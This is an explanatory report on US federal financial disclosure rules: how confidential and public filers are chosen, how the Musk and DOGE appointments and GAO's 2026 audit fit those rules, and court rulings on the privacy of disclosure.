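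Form 450 omits these items because its purpose is narrower. OGE has exempted diversified mutual funds from section 208, so the $90,000 fund cannot give the contracting officer a conflict of interest under that law. An ordinary bank account is also unlikely to affect his work. The executive must list both because Congress set the contents of the public report by statute, and OGE cannot change them. OGE has revised the confidential form several times, and in 2018 it raised the reporting threshold for certain kinds of income from $200 to $1,000. GAO recommended in 2024 that Congress consider updating the public requirements too, because earlier evaluations had found parts of them outdated or unnecessary.

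The exemption for sector funds, which concentrate on a single industry, covers holdings of up to $50,000. Form 450 does not show values, so a reviewer who sees a sector fund on it cannot tell whether the exemption applies without asking the filer. In 2006 one agency proposed that confidential filers report only mutual funds worth more than $50,000, which would also have spared them from working out which funds were diversified. OGE pointed out that the limit applies to all of an employee's funds in the affected sector combined. An employee with two drug-industry funds worth $30,000 each would have a disqualifying interest of $60,000 but would have reported neither fund under the proposal.

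The confidential report also misses some holdings. An annual filer lists assets worth more than $1,000 at the end of the year and sources that produced more than $1,000 in investment income during the year. If the contracting officer buys $40,000 of a bidder's stock in March and sells it in September for a gain of $800, he never has to report the stock unless dividends bring his income from it above $1,000. He could spend those six months writing the requirements for a contract the company wants. The executive would have to report each trade within 45 days.

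Confidential filers do not submit a report when they leave a filing position, and they pay no late fee. But their tier handles temporary service better in one respect. An employee who acts as an executive from November to March can avoid a public report because the count of days restarts on January 1. The same employee acting as a contracting officer would have to file an entry report, because the confidential requirement depends on expected service over the following 12 months.

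### Who can see a confidential report

Agencies have no discretion to publish a confidential report, even if they decide a contracting officer's holdings have become newsworthy. OGE's rules treat the reports as exempt from the Freedom of Information Act. However, statutes require certain employees at some agencies to disclose particular facts publicly. If such an agency collects those facts on Form 450 for convenience, it can release them but nothing else on the form.

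An agency ethics official is the main reader, sometimes with help from a paralegal or an ethics specialist. The explanatory page *OGE Form 450* notes that some agencies also have the filer's supervisor review and sign the form. The supervisor knows which contracts the employee is about to work on, which the ethics official may not know. But the employee then has to reveal investments and debts to the person who decides on their assignments and promotions.

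The quality of an agency's review matters more when reports are confidential, because journalists and rival bidders cannot check them for what the reviewer missed. In 2025 agencies certified or closed 378,152 confidential reports from regular employees and gave 94 percent of them an initial review within 60 days. As reasons for late certification, 51 agencies cited waiting for more information and 19 cited remedial action, so at least some reviewers follow up on the reports.

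### Supplemental reports and approved alternatives

Agencies that need more information than Form 450 collects may, with OGE's written approval, require supplemental reports on matters specific to their work. According to GAO, the Food and Drug Administration requires its public and confidential filers to disclose all their financial interests in "significantly regulated organizations," such as drug, food and medical device companies. Its rules forbid them to hold such interests. NIH collects additional information from its filers and all its clinical investigators about companies that its programs substantially affect.

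Supplemental reports are confidential even when public filers submit them. A senior official at the Food and Drug Administration can file one report that anyone may request and another that only the agency sees. Congress set the contents of the public report for the whole government, and the supplement lets an agency deal with its own risks without publishing more about its executives.

An agency may also replace Form 450 with another procedure if OGE approves it. In 2025, regular employees filed 46,214 reports on approved alternative forms, about one in eight of their confidential reports. In its 2005 proposal, OGE suggested that alternatives might suit advisory committee members and employees who work only on individual cases. It also said that a program of training and counseling could make a form unnecessary at some agencies.

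In one of OGE's examples, an auditor regularly examines possible loan improprieties at banks. Before each case, she checks the file for conflicts of interest. If she finds none, she signs and dates a certification and gives it to the head of her division. If she cannot sign, she tells the division head, and the division either reassigns the case or considers a waiver.

This procedure fixes the worst timing problem of the annual form. If the auditor buys a bank's stock in January, she has to consider it before her next case involving that bank, whereas it might not appear in an annual report for 13 months. But nobody else sees what she owns, so she has to recognize any conflict herself, including one created by her husband's investments or by a company related to the bank. An agency could combine the two methods by keeping an annual report on file and adding a short certification before each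 case, but that would increase the paperwork that alternatives are supposed to reduce.

Another approach saves work for employees whose finances rarely change. They certify that they have nothing new to report and the same duties as before, and they attach their last Form 450. OGE introduced a similar certificate, Form 450-A, across the executive branch in 1997. When it surveyed agencies two years later, 34 of the 44 that replied had used the certificate, and ethics officials at 30 of those were satisfied. Many still complained of extra work, such as finding old reports for filers who had not kept copies.

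### Choosing the positions and contesting the choice

Each agency decides which of its positions meet the test. The decision requires managers' knowledge of the work and ethics officials' knowledge of the rules. Under a Department of Agriculture directive, a classification specialist from the personnel staff also advises managers on a potential filer's duties and the authority that goes with the job description. This advice is less reliable if the description is out of date. According to GAO, OGE has a worksheet of questions for ethics officials making these decisions.

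The agency head or a delegate decides an employee's complaint about having to file, and that decision is final under section 2634.906. The agency that chose the position therefore also rules on the complaint, with no further appeal to OGE. OGE can give general guidance and inspect the agency's program, but employees with the same duties at different agencies can still get different decisions about whether they must file.

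An employee can use the complaint procedure to object to filing, but the rules offer no comparable way for a losing bidder or a colleague to argue that someone else should file. Outsiders would struggle to make that argument anyway, because OGE chose not to require agencies to publish their lists of who must file.

### Evidence of too many or too few filers

The most direct evidence on how well agencies choose filers dates from the 1990s. In 1994 the Office of Government Ethics (OGE) found that its 1992 rules, which had dropped the general GS-13 minimum, had unintentionally increased the number of confidential filers at many agencies, and it strongly urged those agencies to reconsider their designations. Five years later it surveyed agencies again and published the results in *Additional Information Concerning OGE's Review of the Confidential Financial Disclosure System*.

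OGE started from 56 agencies that had each required at least 100 confidential reports in 1998 and together accounted for 99 percent of the 270,317 required across the executive branch. OGE chose 50 agencies in five size groups by judgment rather than at random and contacted an official at each. By July 16, 1999, 44 had replied.

Of those 44 officials, 36 had reconsidered their agency's designations since the new system began. Most were not worried about the number of filing positions, though some thought it was still too high, and nine believed they could reduce it further. Some agencies had tried setting a minimum grade or a minimum value of contracts or grants under the employee's control. The agencies with the highest thresholds appeared to be the ones that no longer worried about the number of filing positions.

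Officials also reported that managers tended to cast "a wider net" than ethics staff when designating positions. This is understandable, since a manager who leaves out a position may be blamed for a later scandal, while the work of completing and reviewing an unnecessary report falls to the employee and the ethics office.

Twenty-six officials thought the system as a whole served its purpose, three were unsure, and 15 did not think it was useful. Seven of those 15 wanted to abolish it. Several complained that it cost too much for what it achieved, but none proposed another way to detect conflicts of interest.

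These answers suggest that some agencies required too many reports, but they cannot show how many, because OGE asked for officials' opinions instead of comparing a sample of jobs with the rule. The officials also had a stake in the answer, since fewer filers meant less work for them. Officials at an agency with a high threshold may have stopped worrying only because they had fewer forms to review, even if the agency no longer collected reports from employees with real conflicts. The survey offers even less evidence about agencies with too few filers, since an ethics office has little reason to notice a report it never requested.

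The number of required reports has risen by about half since 1998. That increase does not prove that agencies designate too many filers, because the government may have had more contracts and grants to manage. The 2025 total was also slightly lower than the number filed in 2023, which GAO put at no less than 422,278.

The time spent on unnecessary reports is easier to estimate. An edition of the Office of Government Ethics' *OGE Form 450* estimates that the form takes an average of three hours to complete. At that rate, the 334,283 standard forms that regular employees filed in 2025 took about a million hours, not counting review. Agencies reported only 12 disciplinary actions that year for violations of section 208, across all employees. That count is a poor measure of the benefits of disclosure, since a successful report leads an employee to sell a stock or stay out of a matter before any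 violation occurs.

Recent inspections by the Office of Government Ethics (OGE) show that the ratio of required confidential reports to employees varies widely among agencies. OGE's *Ethics Program Inspection Report* (2026) on the General Services Administration, which buys goods and manages buildings for other agencies, lists 7,048 required confidential reports and 10,564 full-time employees, or about two reports for every three employees. OGE's *Ethics Program Inspection Report* (2024) on the Office of Personnel Management lists 417 reports and 2,956 employees, or about one for every seven. OGE's *Ethics Program Inspection Report* (2026) on the White House's Office of Administration lists 128 reports and 255 employees, or about one for every two.

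The high figure at the General Services Administration is not surprising, since the agency's main business is procurement. But a typist in a purchasing office should not have to file, and the ratio does not show how many of the 7,048 reports came from such employees. The ratios are also rough, because staff come and go during the year.

Inspectors at the General Services Administration checked whether the agency had written procedures, stored reports securely, and collected and reviewed them on time. The agency did well, with every sampled annual report and 92 percent of sampled entry reports arriving by the deadline. Inspectors also checked whether the personnel office told ethics officials about new appointments to filing positions, but they did not test whether the agency had chosen those positions correctly. To test that, OGE would have to sample jobs that require reports and jobs that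 don't, interview the employees and their supervisors about who really makes the decisions, and compare the answers with the rule.

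## Elon Musk and other temporary appointees: when rank and power diverge

Congress mostly used grade and pay to decide which officials were powerful enough to report publicly. Those measures work poorly for someone who has no grade and draws no salary. In early 2025 Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, advised President Trump on cutting staff, regulations and contracts across the federal government. The White House put him in the confidential tier, which also covers contracting officers and factory inspectors.

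Musk was a special government employee, a temporary status limited to 130 days in any 365-day period. Presidents use it to bring in outside experts who keep their private jobs, so conflicts of interest are likely.

### Which tier a temporary appointee belongs to

A special government employee must file a public financial disclosure report if the agency expects the person to serve more than 60 days in a calendar year and the position meets the rank test. A position outside the General Schedule meets that test if its basic pay is at least 120 percent of the GS-15 minimum (about $150,160 in 2025) or if the director of the Office of Government Ethics finds it to be "of equal classification."

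Other temporary appointees file confidentially if they make policy, sit on an advisory committee, or meet the function test that covers contracting officers. Here is how the rules would treat five imaginary appointees in 2025, all outside the General Schedule:

| Appointee | Expected days in the year | Annual rate of pay | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant on drug approvals | 90 | $170,000 | Public |
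| Same consultant, shorter appointment | 50 | $170,000 | Confidential |
| Advisory committee member | 4 | None | Confidential |
| White House policy adviser | 120 | None | Confidential, on the White House's reading |
| Data-entry clerk | 100 | $50,000 | None |

The first consultant earns only about $59,000 for 90 days of work but files publicly because the test uses the annual rate of pay. Few temporary appointees serve that long at that rate. GAO's *DOGE* (2026), an audit of staff who worked on the same program as Musk, reports that the executive branch had 38,913 special government employees in 2023. Only 162 (about one in 240) filed public reports, while 30,334 filed confidential ones. Agencies excused more than 8,600 from all or part of the confidential requirement.

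A temporary appointee who meets both conditions for public filing may still be able to keep the report private. Under section 2634.205 of the eCFR, OGE's director may waive public reporting "in unusual circumstances" for a special government employee who serves fewer than 130 days in a calendar year. The director must find that the person can provide services the government specially needs, that the person's outside job or finances are unlikely to create a conflict of interest, and that public disclosure is unnecessary.

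The appointee applies for the waiver through the agency, normally within 10 days of learning that the post requires a public report, and attaches the completed report. If the director grants the waiver, the report stays private but the public can see the cover letter, which names the person and the position. If the director refuses, the report becomes public and the letter stays private.

Musk could hardly have qualified for this waiver, because his companies held large government contracts. But the White House maintained that he was not a public filer, so it did not need the waiver.

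### The White House's position and its critics

On January 20, 2025, the President renamed the U.S. Digital Service, a government technology office, the U.S. DOGE (Department of Government Efficiency) Service and made it a separate unit of the Executive Office of the President. On February 3, the White House confirmed that Elon Musk was a special government employee. An official added that he would not be on the payroll, according to *White House confirms Elon Musk is a ‘special government employee’* (Rogelberg, 2025). Later that week, the White House stated that Musk, as an "unpaid special government employee who is not a commissioned officer," would file a confidential financial disclosure report.

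Being unpaid matters under the rank test. The lack of a commission made no legal difference, because the rule on commissioned White House staff excludes special government employees.

Musk's formal position revealed little about his influence. In a court filing of February 17, the administration described him as a senior adviser in the White House Office with no position in the DOGE Service. Two days later, the President called him the leader of the overall DOGE effort.

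Senator Elizabeth Warren and seven other Democrats in Congress had written to Musk on February 13, accusing him of exploiting a loophole. Their letter (Office of Senator Warren, 2025) cited press reports that his companies had won more than $3 billion in federal contracts over the past year and faced at least 32 federal investigations, complaints and other enforcement actions. It also noted that Musk's X was starting a digital wallet service with Visa while DOGE was trying to close the bureau that regulates such wallets.

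The letter asked Musk to publish a full report by February 19. That was 30 days after the inauguration, so it may also have been the legal deadline for his first confidential report. The senators complained that he had apparently begun work before filing anything. The rules allow most new filers in both tiers to do so, but it is harder to justify for someone whose team gained access to the Treasury's payment systems in his first weeks.

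Richard Painter, the chief White House ethics lawyer under President George W. Bush, also called the arrangement a loophole but accepted that Musk could use it. He said in Axios' *Musk adds "special government employee" to resume* that Musk's functions went far beyond those of any special government employee he had heard of. Painter predicted that if Musk served more than 130 days, someone would argue that he was really a full-time official whose report should be public.

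That argument would have faced several problems. If every day from the inauguration counts, the 130th day was May 29, and Musk left that month. According to a Commerce Department ethics briefing that Rogelberg quotes, someone who unexpectedly exceeds the limit keeps the status for the rest of the 365-day period, and the agency reconsiders it for the next one. Losing the status also would not have settled the matter, because the same pay test applies to regular employees. An unpaid regular employee without a commission could make the argument the White House made for Musk.

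Other critics were more concerned about Musk's power than about his disclosure form. Kathleen Clark, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, told Bloomberg that Trump had in effect given him "the keys to the candy store." Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, warned that a contractor with access to confidential government information could gain an unfair advantage over competitors. Publishing Musk's finances would not have removed that advantage, though it could have helped competitors know where to look for it.

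### Whether an unpaid post has a rate of basic pay

The rank test covers a job outside the General Schedule if its "rate of basic pay" is fixed at or above the 120 percent line. The White House reads this to mean that an unpaid job has no such rate, or a rate of zero. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Disclosure by Federal Officials and Publication of Disclosure Reports* gives this reading some support by describing public filers as employees "compensated at a rate of pay over a particular amount."

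On the other reading, the rule applies to the position's rate of pay rather than to what its holder receives. If the White House had set a salary of $180,000 for Musk's post and he had declined it, he would still have owed a public report because the position's rate was above the reporting threshold. If the White House created the post without a salary, there was no rate to compare. The White House did not explain which it had done, and the choice would have made no difference to his influence.

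OGE's advice on pay ranges also supports the White House's position. *Determining the Public Financial Disclosure Requirements for Non-Standard Pay Systems* (2007) told agencies to treat executive-level employees as public filers if the lowest pay in their grade or range reached the 120 percent line. A broad pay band that starts below that line therefore does not by itself make anyone in it a public filer. By the same logic, a White House pay range that started at zero would not have made Musk one. On the pay test alone, the White House had the better argument, unless it had fixed a salary that he turned down.

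OGE's director could also have made Musk a public filer, without any change in the law, by finding that his position was "of equal classification." The 2007 advice mentions this option for employees whom the pay rule leaves out. *Equal Classification Requests*, a related OGE document, describes the jobs covered by the rank test, including those of equal classification, as "typically filled by employees in executive-level positions." A presidential adviser who leads a government-wide program fits that description, and nothing in the rule limits the option to paid positions.

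House Oversight Democrats (2025) made a similar argument on May 1, asking that Musk file publicly like employees in positions equivalent to the Senior Executive Service. But they sent the request to the White House counsel, and the decision belonged to OGE's director. The 2007 advice also describes agencies as the ones that seek equal classification, and the White House had already announced that Musk would file confidentially. GAO's account of OGE's contacts with the White House mentions no finding of equal classification.

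The rule for political aides probably does not cover White House staff, even though it does not exclude special government employees and advising the President is plainly confidential work. The rule applies to jobs that are outside the competitive service because of their "confidential or policy-making character." White House jobs are probably outside it because a separate law lets the President hire staff without following the civil service rules.

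Oddly, this rule could cover people with much less influence than Musk. GAO found 15 DOGE staff with Schedule C political appointments, four of them special government employees. Someone in that position would normally have to file publicly after serving more than 60 days.

A public report would have revealed little about Musk's main holdings, Tesla and SpaceX, which were already well known and would have fallen in the form's highest value band, "greater than $50,000,000." It would have been more useful for showing what people did not know, such as his creditors, smaller investments and outside positions. He would also have had to report stock trades within 45 days, so the public could have compared them with DOGE's decisions about particular agencies and contractors.

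### David Sacks's published waiver

David Sacks, the President's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, was also a special government employee who did not have to file publicly, but the public learned much more about his finances. The White House counsel, David Warrington, gave him a limited waiver of section 208, the criminal conflict-of-interest statute, and posted the 11-page memo online. According to NBC Los Angeles' *How the White House is handling Elon Musk and potential conflicts*, the memo described how Sacks had tried to sell assets that posed conflicts. The waiver allowed him to work on "certain particular matters regarding regulation and policy related to the digital asset industry."

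This kind of waiver permits the employee to act despite a conflict, and agencies must release it on request. The waiver in section 2634.205 only keeps a financial report private.

When NBC asked about a waiver for Musk, the White House counsel's office replied that it had "no disclosures responsive to your request." The press secretary said Musk had promised to stay out of matters that posed a conflict. Walter Shaub, a former OGE director who resigned during Trump's first term, argued that a waiver for Musk "could not be justified" because he was a government contractor with interests throughout the government.

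Musk may well not have needed a waiver, because an employee who stays out of every matter that affects his companies does not break section 208. But the White House does not have to publish any record of a recusal, so the public could not see which matters he had promised to avoid or whether he had avoided them.

The waiver rules therefore reveal more about an official who asks permission to act despite a conflict than about one who promises to recuse himself. Recusal is usually the better protection when an official has one or two holdings and a narrow job. It is harder to carry out and check when the official's companies deal with many agencies and his job covers nearly all of them.

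### GAO's 2026 audit of DOGE staff

GAO tried to find out whether other DOGE staff had filed reports. Its audit covers January 20, 2025, to January 31, 2026. GAO identified 206 people who worked on DOGE's program and held positions in the Executive Office of the President, a count that leaves out people who worked for DOGE only at other agencies. At least 27 of the 206 were special government employees: Musk at the White House Office and 26 at agencies outside the Executive Office. The number may be higher, because GAO could not determine the status of more than 150 others.

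GAO asked 25 agencies for information. Nine supplied records on 64 people, and six said they had nobody who met GAO's criteria. The other ten, including the Departments of State and Health and Human Services, had not provided what GAO asked for by July 23, 2026. The Executive Office answered some questions but supplied no training records or financial reports and did not respond to requests for interviews. GAO also sent letters to Musk through Tesla. Someone signed for the letters, but GAO received no reply.

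The records contained first reports from 38 of the 64 people, 18 public and 20 confidential. Thirty-five people filed with the agencies, two with the White House Office, and one elsewhere in the Executive Office. Seven missed the 30-day deadline. Reviewers certified 31 of the 38 reports within the normal 60 days and three later. They never certified the other four, all public, so the agencies did not complete the conflict review for those reports.

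The other 26 people did not necessarily break the rules. GAO counted the reports it received, and most of the gaps have an innocent explanation:

- Twenty-two were on loan to the Justice Department, the General Services Administration, the Social Security Administration or the Environmental Protection Agency. OGE's guidance is that an employee on loan generally files with the home agency.
- Two were special government employees at the General Services Administration who left before their reports were due.
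- The last two were an Agriculture Department employee and a person on loan from the Office of Personnel Management to the White House. GAO does not explain why it received no reports for them.

Some of the 26 may not have had to file, since a programmer who makes no decisions about contracts or policy can fall outside both tiers. The 38 reports are also weak evidence that DOGE staff as a whole complied, because they come from less than a fifth of the 206, and the agencies that answered GAO may be the ones with the best records.

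The audit offers better evidence of a problem with staff loans. A home agency may review a report without knowing enough about the employee's temporary duties elsewhere. In one of GAO's examples, a special government employee works for a company that competes for federal transportation contracts, and a loan to another agency would give the employee access to sensitive data about the company's competitors. The receiving agency can spot that conflict only if it sees the report or asks about the outside job. OGE expects the two agencies to share this information. The Interior Department obtained copies of reports its DOGE staff had filed in the Executive Office, but it never received a certified report for one of them.

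### OGE since February 2025

President Trump fired OGE's director, David Huitema, in the same week as the senators' letter. The law sets a five-year term for the director but does not restrict the President's power to end it early. OGE reported that the President announced Michael Chamberlain's nomination as director on June 23, 2026, more than 16 months after the firing. OGE still had an acting director that August, when GAO sent its report.

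OGE's director makes several of the decisions that could have affected Musk, including findings of equal classification and waivers of public reporting. An acting director can make them too, but would have had reason to hesitate before overruling the White House just after the President removed the previous director. OGE is part of the executive branch, and its officials told GAO that its policy positions may reflect the views of the administration in office.

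OGE did raise conflicts of interest. In February 2025 it advised ethics officials in the Executive Office on when employees with outside jobs must recuse themselves. In March and April it asked the White House what it had done about congressional complaints concerning Musk and other DOGE staff. The White House's ethics official answered that the office had improved its processes. OGE considered the response sufficient and closed the matter.

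OGE's authority over the White House was already weak before 2025. OGE officials told GAO that several earlier administrations had refused to cooperate with a review of Executive Office ethics programs because some of the Executive Office's units do not meet the legal definition of an "agency." They also said OGE had not reviewed any such program since 2023, though they may have said this before OGE published its 2026 inspection of the Office of Administration, which is part of the Executive Office.

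OGE officials were unsure who in the Executive Office was responsible for ethics among DOGE staff. They had helped review reports from White House Office employees, but not from DOGE Service employees specifically. They had no plans to inspect the DOGE Service within four years, because its temporary organization ended on July 4, 2026. GAO pointed out that the larger DOGE Service had not ended.

OGE continued to inspect ordinary agencies. In June 2026 alone it announced reviews of five, with zero to eight recommendations each. Its oversight gap is therefore largest at the White House, where the most powerful temporary appointees tend to work.

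### Ways to change the rules

The Democrats' letters asked Musk to disclose voluntarily, and even if he had agreed, the next unpaid adviser could have refused. For a lasting solution, Congress could treat an unpaid position as if it paid the same as a comparable paid one. This would probably add few public filers, because most advisory committee members serve far fewer than 60 days a year. The agency would have to choose the comparable job, but it already makes similar judgments when it sets salaries.

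A simpler change would be to end the exemption for special government employees in the rule on commissioned White House staff, but this would not have covered Musk, who had no commission. The President could also avoid the rule by not giving commissions to future advisers.

A third option is to use a function test for public reports as well as confidential ones. Congress could, for example, require a public report from anyone who spends more than 60 days advising the President on contracts, staffing or regulation at several agencies. This comes closest to measuring power directly. But the White House should not have the final say on whether its own staff meet the description. OGE could decide, though its decisions would carry more weight if the President could not fire its director at will.

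Supporters of the current system argue that publicity would drive away experts. A White House official told NBC that outside business interests were the point of the special category, and Warrington argued in a memo for Sacks that experience in the digital asset industry was essential to the job. Both points are stronger arguments against making experts sell their businesses than against making them list their assets. The concern about publicity has some force for experts whose private partners or creditors want to stay anonymous, but section 2634.205 already provides a waiver for experts whose finances are unlikely to create a conflict.

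None of these changes would stop an adviser from working for up to 30 days before filing. Defense Department officials told GAO that all of the department's special government employees must submit their reports and have a supervisor review them before appointment. The White House could adopt the same practice without waiting for Congress. It would delay some appointments, but without it, someone who may serve only 130 days could finish nearly a quarter of the job before filing.

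## Court rulings on disclosure required by position without suspicion

Officials whom nobody had accused of anything brought the leading lawsuits over financial disclosure because they did not want to open their finances to the public. Musk's critics had the opposite complaint, that a powerful man could keep his report private. Federal appeals courts ruled against state senators in 1978, federal judges in 1979, and New York fire and police commanders in 1983. The courts' reasons for allowing publication changed as the plaintiffs became less accountable to voters.

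### Florida's state senators

In 1976 Florida voters approved the "Sunshine Amendment" to the state constitution by nearly four to one, after three statewide officials faced indictments for selling their influence. An earlier law had required officials to list their main sources of income and larger holdings, but not their dollar amounts. The amendment required elected officials to file a sworn public statement each year giving their net worth and the value of each asset and debt above $1,000, along with a tax return or a list of every source of income above $1,000. Five state senators sued, saying they would resign rather than comply.

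In *Plante v. Gonzalez* (1978), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that then covered Florida, divided the senators' privacy claim into two parts. The Supreme Court had recently distinguished the freedom to make certain intimate decisions from the interest in keeping personal matters private, and the senators invoked both. They argued that families decide on investments together and that publishing a family's wealth could attract kidnappers.

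The judges rejected the argument that disclosure interferes with family decisions, because it takes no choice away from a family. They thought any influence a financial report might have on a decision to marry or have children was too slight to matter under the Constitution.

The judges gave more weight to the senators' confidentiality argument. They agreed that the Constitution gives financial privacy some protection and that the law needed more than a rational reason, since otherwise a state could demand public reports from anyone. They adopted a balancing test, which compares the interests a law serves with those it harms. Florida's interests were helping voters judge officials, deterring corruption and building public confidence. The judges doubted that reports would help much in prosecuting officials who had already broken the law. They called the senators' interest in privacy substantial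 but ruled that people who run for office must expect less privacy.

The court then applied the test to separate features of the law. The senators asked to report their assets in ranges instead of exact values, and the judges replied that listing an asset at $13,217 reveals little more than placing it between $10,000 and $15,000. The senators' best argument was for sending their reports only to the state ethics commission. The court accepted that confidential reports could deter some corruption and detect some misconduct, but held that the state could inform voters only by making the reports public.

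That reason for publication depends on elections, so it gives little support for publishing the report of a career executive, who is not elected. The judges also ruled only on what the Constitution permits. "We do not say that it is wise," they wrote, leaving that question to Florida's voters.

### Federal judges and the 1978 act

In the next case, six federal trial judges challenged the Ethics in Government Act itself. They sued on May 14, 1979, the day before their reports were due. Every federal judge had a stake in the outcome, so the appeals court relied on an old rule that lets a judge hear a case when no disinterested judge exists.

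The plaintiffs had filed reports or were willing to, but they did not want the public to see the reports. They feared that criminals and angry litigants would use the information to find targets for kidnapping, arson or murder. They also feared that members of Congress or the executive branch would use it to pressure them, perhaps through the tax authorities.

The Fifth Circuit took these fears seriously in *Duplantier v. United States* (1979). The panel pointed to the armed guards in federal courthouses and admitted that the requirements would "chip away at judicial independence." It applied the balancing test from the Florida case and again ruled for the government. The law already required judges to withdraw from cases in which they had a financial interest, and public reports would help enforce that rule. The confirmation process could screen out unsuitable nominees, but it could not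 monitor judges once they were on the bench. On privacy, the panel reasoned that judges had chosen to hold public office, even though they were not elected.

Litigants therefore replaced voters as the main audience for the reports. This works well for judges, because a party to a lawsuit has a strong motive to look up the judge and can ask the judge to withdraw. The act also put a copy of each report in the judge's own courthouse. A Treasury executive who manages a budget office has no comparable audience. The panel's other main reason, public confidence in government, applies to her, but it could apply to almost any civil servant.

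The judges also complained that Congress had singled them out. The panel answered that Congress needed only a rational basis for requiring reports from senior officials but not from the general public. Because that test is lenient, a court is unlikely to ask whether Congress should have set the threshold one grade higher or lower.

### New York's salary line

New York City required reports from much less prominent people. Its law covered elected officials, agency heads and their deputies because of their offices, and other city employees who earned $30,000 or more. The plaintiffs included fire chiefs, police captains, and the doctors who decide whether firefighters and police officers are fit for duty, along with their spouses. The plaintiffs from the fire department made up about 4 percent of the department's roughly 9,500 uniformed staff.

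Filers had to report sources of income, gifts, debts and investments, with values in broad bands, and the public could ask to see the reports. A filer could ask the city to withhold any item. If someone then requested the report, the city's Board of Ethics considered whether the item was highly personal, related to the filer's duties, or involved an actual or potential conflict of interest. State courts had struck down an earlier version of the law because it had no such procedure.

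In *Slevin v. City of New York* (1982), a judge in the Southern District of New York allowed the city to collect the reports but not to make them public. The Second Circuit allowed both in *Barry v. City of New York* (1983). The appeals court agreed that publication intrudes much more than filing, and that the city had a weaker interest in it. But it accepted the city's argument that publicity would push the city's own officials to act. In 1972, an investigating commission had found that the city made no serious inquiry into police corruption until the press reported the allegations.

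That evidence has little bearing on the fire department, which the trial judge said had a "virtually corruption-free history." The appeals court considered the possibility of a conflict enough. A fire chief might own buildings in the area his companies inspect, or a doctor might take money from a firefighter who wants to stay on paid sick leave.

The plaintiffs also challenged the $30,000 salary threshold, and the court accepted most of their criticism. It agreed that some employees below the threshold might have opportunities for corruption and that some above it might not. The judges thought the law would be better if it named job categories. The city admitted that inflation since 1979 might justify a higher threshold.

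The judges upheld the salary line anyway. They applied a standard from a Supreme Court case on campaign finance, under which a classification of this kind survives unless it is "very wide of any reasonable mark." The city maintained that it had too many positions to sort by job, and the judges would not say it was wrong. They allowed a large employer to use salary as a rough substitute to save work, without finding that salary measures power.

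Position was probably a better substitute for suspicion than the plaintiffs suggested. Thompson (1984), in *Public Employees Financial Disclosure Law Requiring Detailed Disclosure from Low-Echelon Employees*, classed the plaintiffs as low-ranking, but a police captain normally commanded a precinct of 100 to 400 officers.

The right to request withholding also made the crude salary threshold easier to accept. New York used salary to decide who filed, but it considered duties and conflicts before making the information public. A fire chief who had to file because of his pay could still ask the board to keep an irrelevant debt private. The federal public tier has no privacy procedure this broad, though the judges noted that the Fifth Circuit had upheld that tier anyway.

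The board had considered 26 requests by the time of the appeal. It granted 16 and denied three, apparently because those three filers had given too little information. Filers withdrew six, and one ended in some other way. The city submitted these figures after the trial, so the plaintiffs could not question the board member who supplied them, but they did not dispute the numbers. An employee who had not claimed privacy before somebody asked for the report could not do so afterward.

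### An unsettled right to financial privacy

All three appeals courts assumed that the Constitution gives some protection against the disclosure of personal facts. The Supreme Court has never clearly decided whether it does. Between 1973 and 1976 it dismissed appeals against disclosure laws in Illinois, Washington and Maryland for lack of a substantial federal question. Those dismissals count as rulings on the merits, but they bind lower courts only on the precise issues in those cases. In 1977 the Court twice recognized an interest in avoiding disclosure of personal matters, but upheld the government program both times.

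Lower courts disagreed about what this meant. The Second Circuit observed in 1983 that most courts accepted the interest and balanced it against the government's reasons, while the Sixth Circuit had questioned whether any general right existed. In *Eisenbud v. Suffolk County* (1988), the Second Circuit applied the same balancing approach to a county disclosure law similar to New York City's.

In *NASA v. Nelson* (2011), contract employees at a NASA laboratory, all in "non-sensitive" positions, objected to parts of a standard background check, including a question about drug treatment. The Supreme Court assumed without deciding that there is a constitutional right to informational privacy, and held that the check would not violate it. The Court relied partly on the government's role as an employer and partly on a federal statute that limits release of the answers. Two justices would have ruled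 that no such right exists.

This reasoning supports confidential filing more strongly than public filing, because the background check was acceptable partly because its file was kept confidential. It also gives confidential filers little constitutional protection. If Congress decided to publish every contracting officer's report, some courts would balance the employees' privacy against the public interest, while others might find no constitutional privacy interest to weigh. For now, these employees' privacy depends mainly on statutes and OGE's rules.

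### Drug tests at the Customs Service

The Supreme Court looked more closely at whether a job justified the intrusion when the government required urine samples. In 1986 the Customs Service began testing employees who sought promotion or transfer to jobs that involved drug interdiction, carrying a gun, or handling classified material, whether or not it suspected them of using drugs. The employees' union argued that the tests were unreasonable searches under the Fourth Amendment.

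In *National Treasury Employees Union v. Von Raab* (1989), five Supreme Court justices upheld drug tests for jobs that involve carrying a gun or intercepting drugs. An officer who uses drugs may be open to bribery or blackmail by smugglers, and one who carries a gun can kill someone through a moment's poor judgment. The Court based each test on a particular danger in the work, not on the employee's grade or salary.

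The Court sent the classified-material category back to the lower court. According to Education Week (1989), the category included student interns and messengers. The justices doubted that people in some of the listed jobs were likely to see sensitive information and suspected that Customs had drawn the category too broadly. They told the lower court to examine how Customs classified material and chose whom to test, and to consider how closely supervisors already watched these employees. OGE uses a similar supervision criterion in its function test.

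New York's salary threshold for disclosure would have been hard to defend under the Supreme Court's approach to drug testing at Customs. The Second Circuit accepted that the threshold covered some people who had no opportunity for corruption, but the Supreme Court would not let Customs test messengers without evidence that they handled secrets.

Urine tests and financial disclosure are different intrusions, and different law governs them. A urine test is a search of the body, and at Customs a monitor stood close enough to listen while the employee produced the sample behind a partition or in a stall. The Congressional Research Service's *Governmental Drug Testing Programs* notes that courts have usually found general concerns about workplace "integrity" insufficient to justify such tests. In the Florida disclosure case, by contrast, the judges thought the interest in honest government was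 so strong that even small advances were important. The Second Circuit doubted that the Fourth Amendment applied to New York's financial reports.

A public financial report is more intrusive than the Customs drug test in other respects. It recurs every year, covers a spouse and children, and is open to the public. The drug test happened once, at promotion, and concerned only the employee, and the service could not give the result to prosecutors without the employee's written consent. The law's stronger protection of the body therefore does not prove that someone filing a financial report has less to lose.

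Justice Scalia, one of four dissenters at the Supreme Court, voted the same day to allow drug and alcohol tests for railway workers because there was evidence that intoxicated crews caused accidents, but he saw no such evidence about Customs staff. His objection could also apply to the New York fire chiefs, whose department had almost no record of corruption. The majority, however, did not require a history of harm before the government acted.

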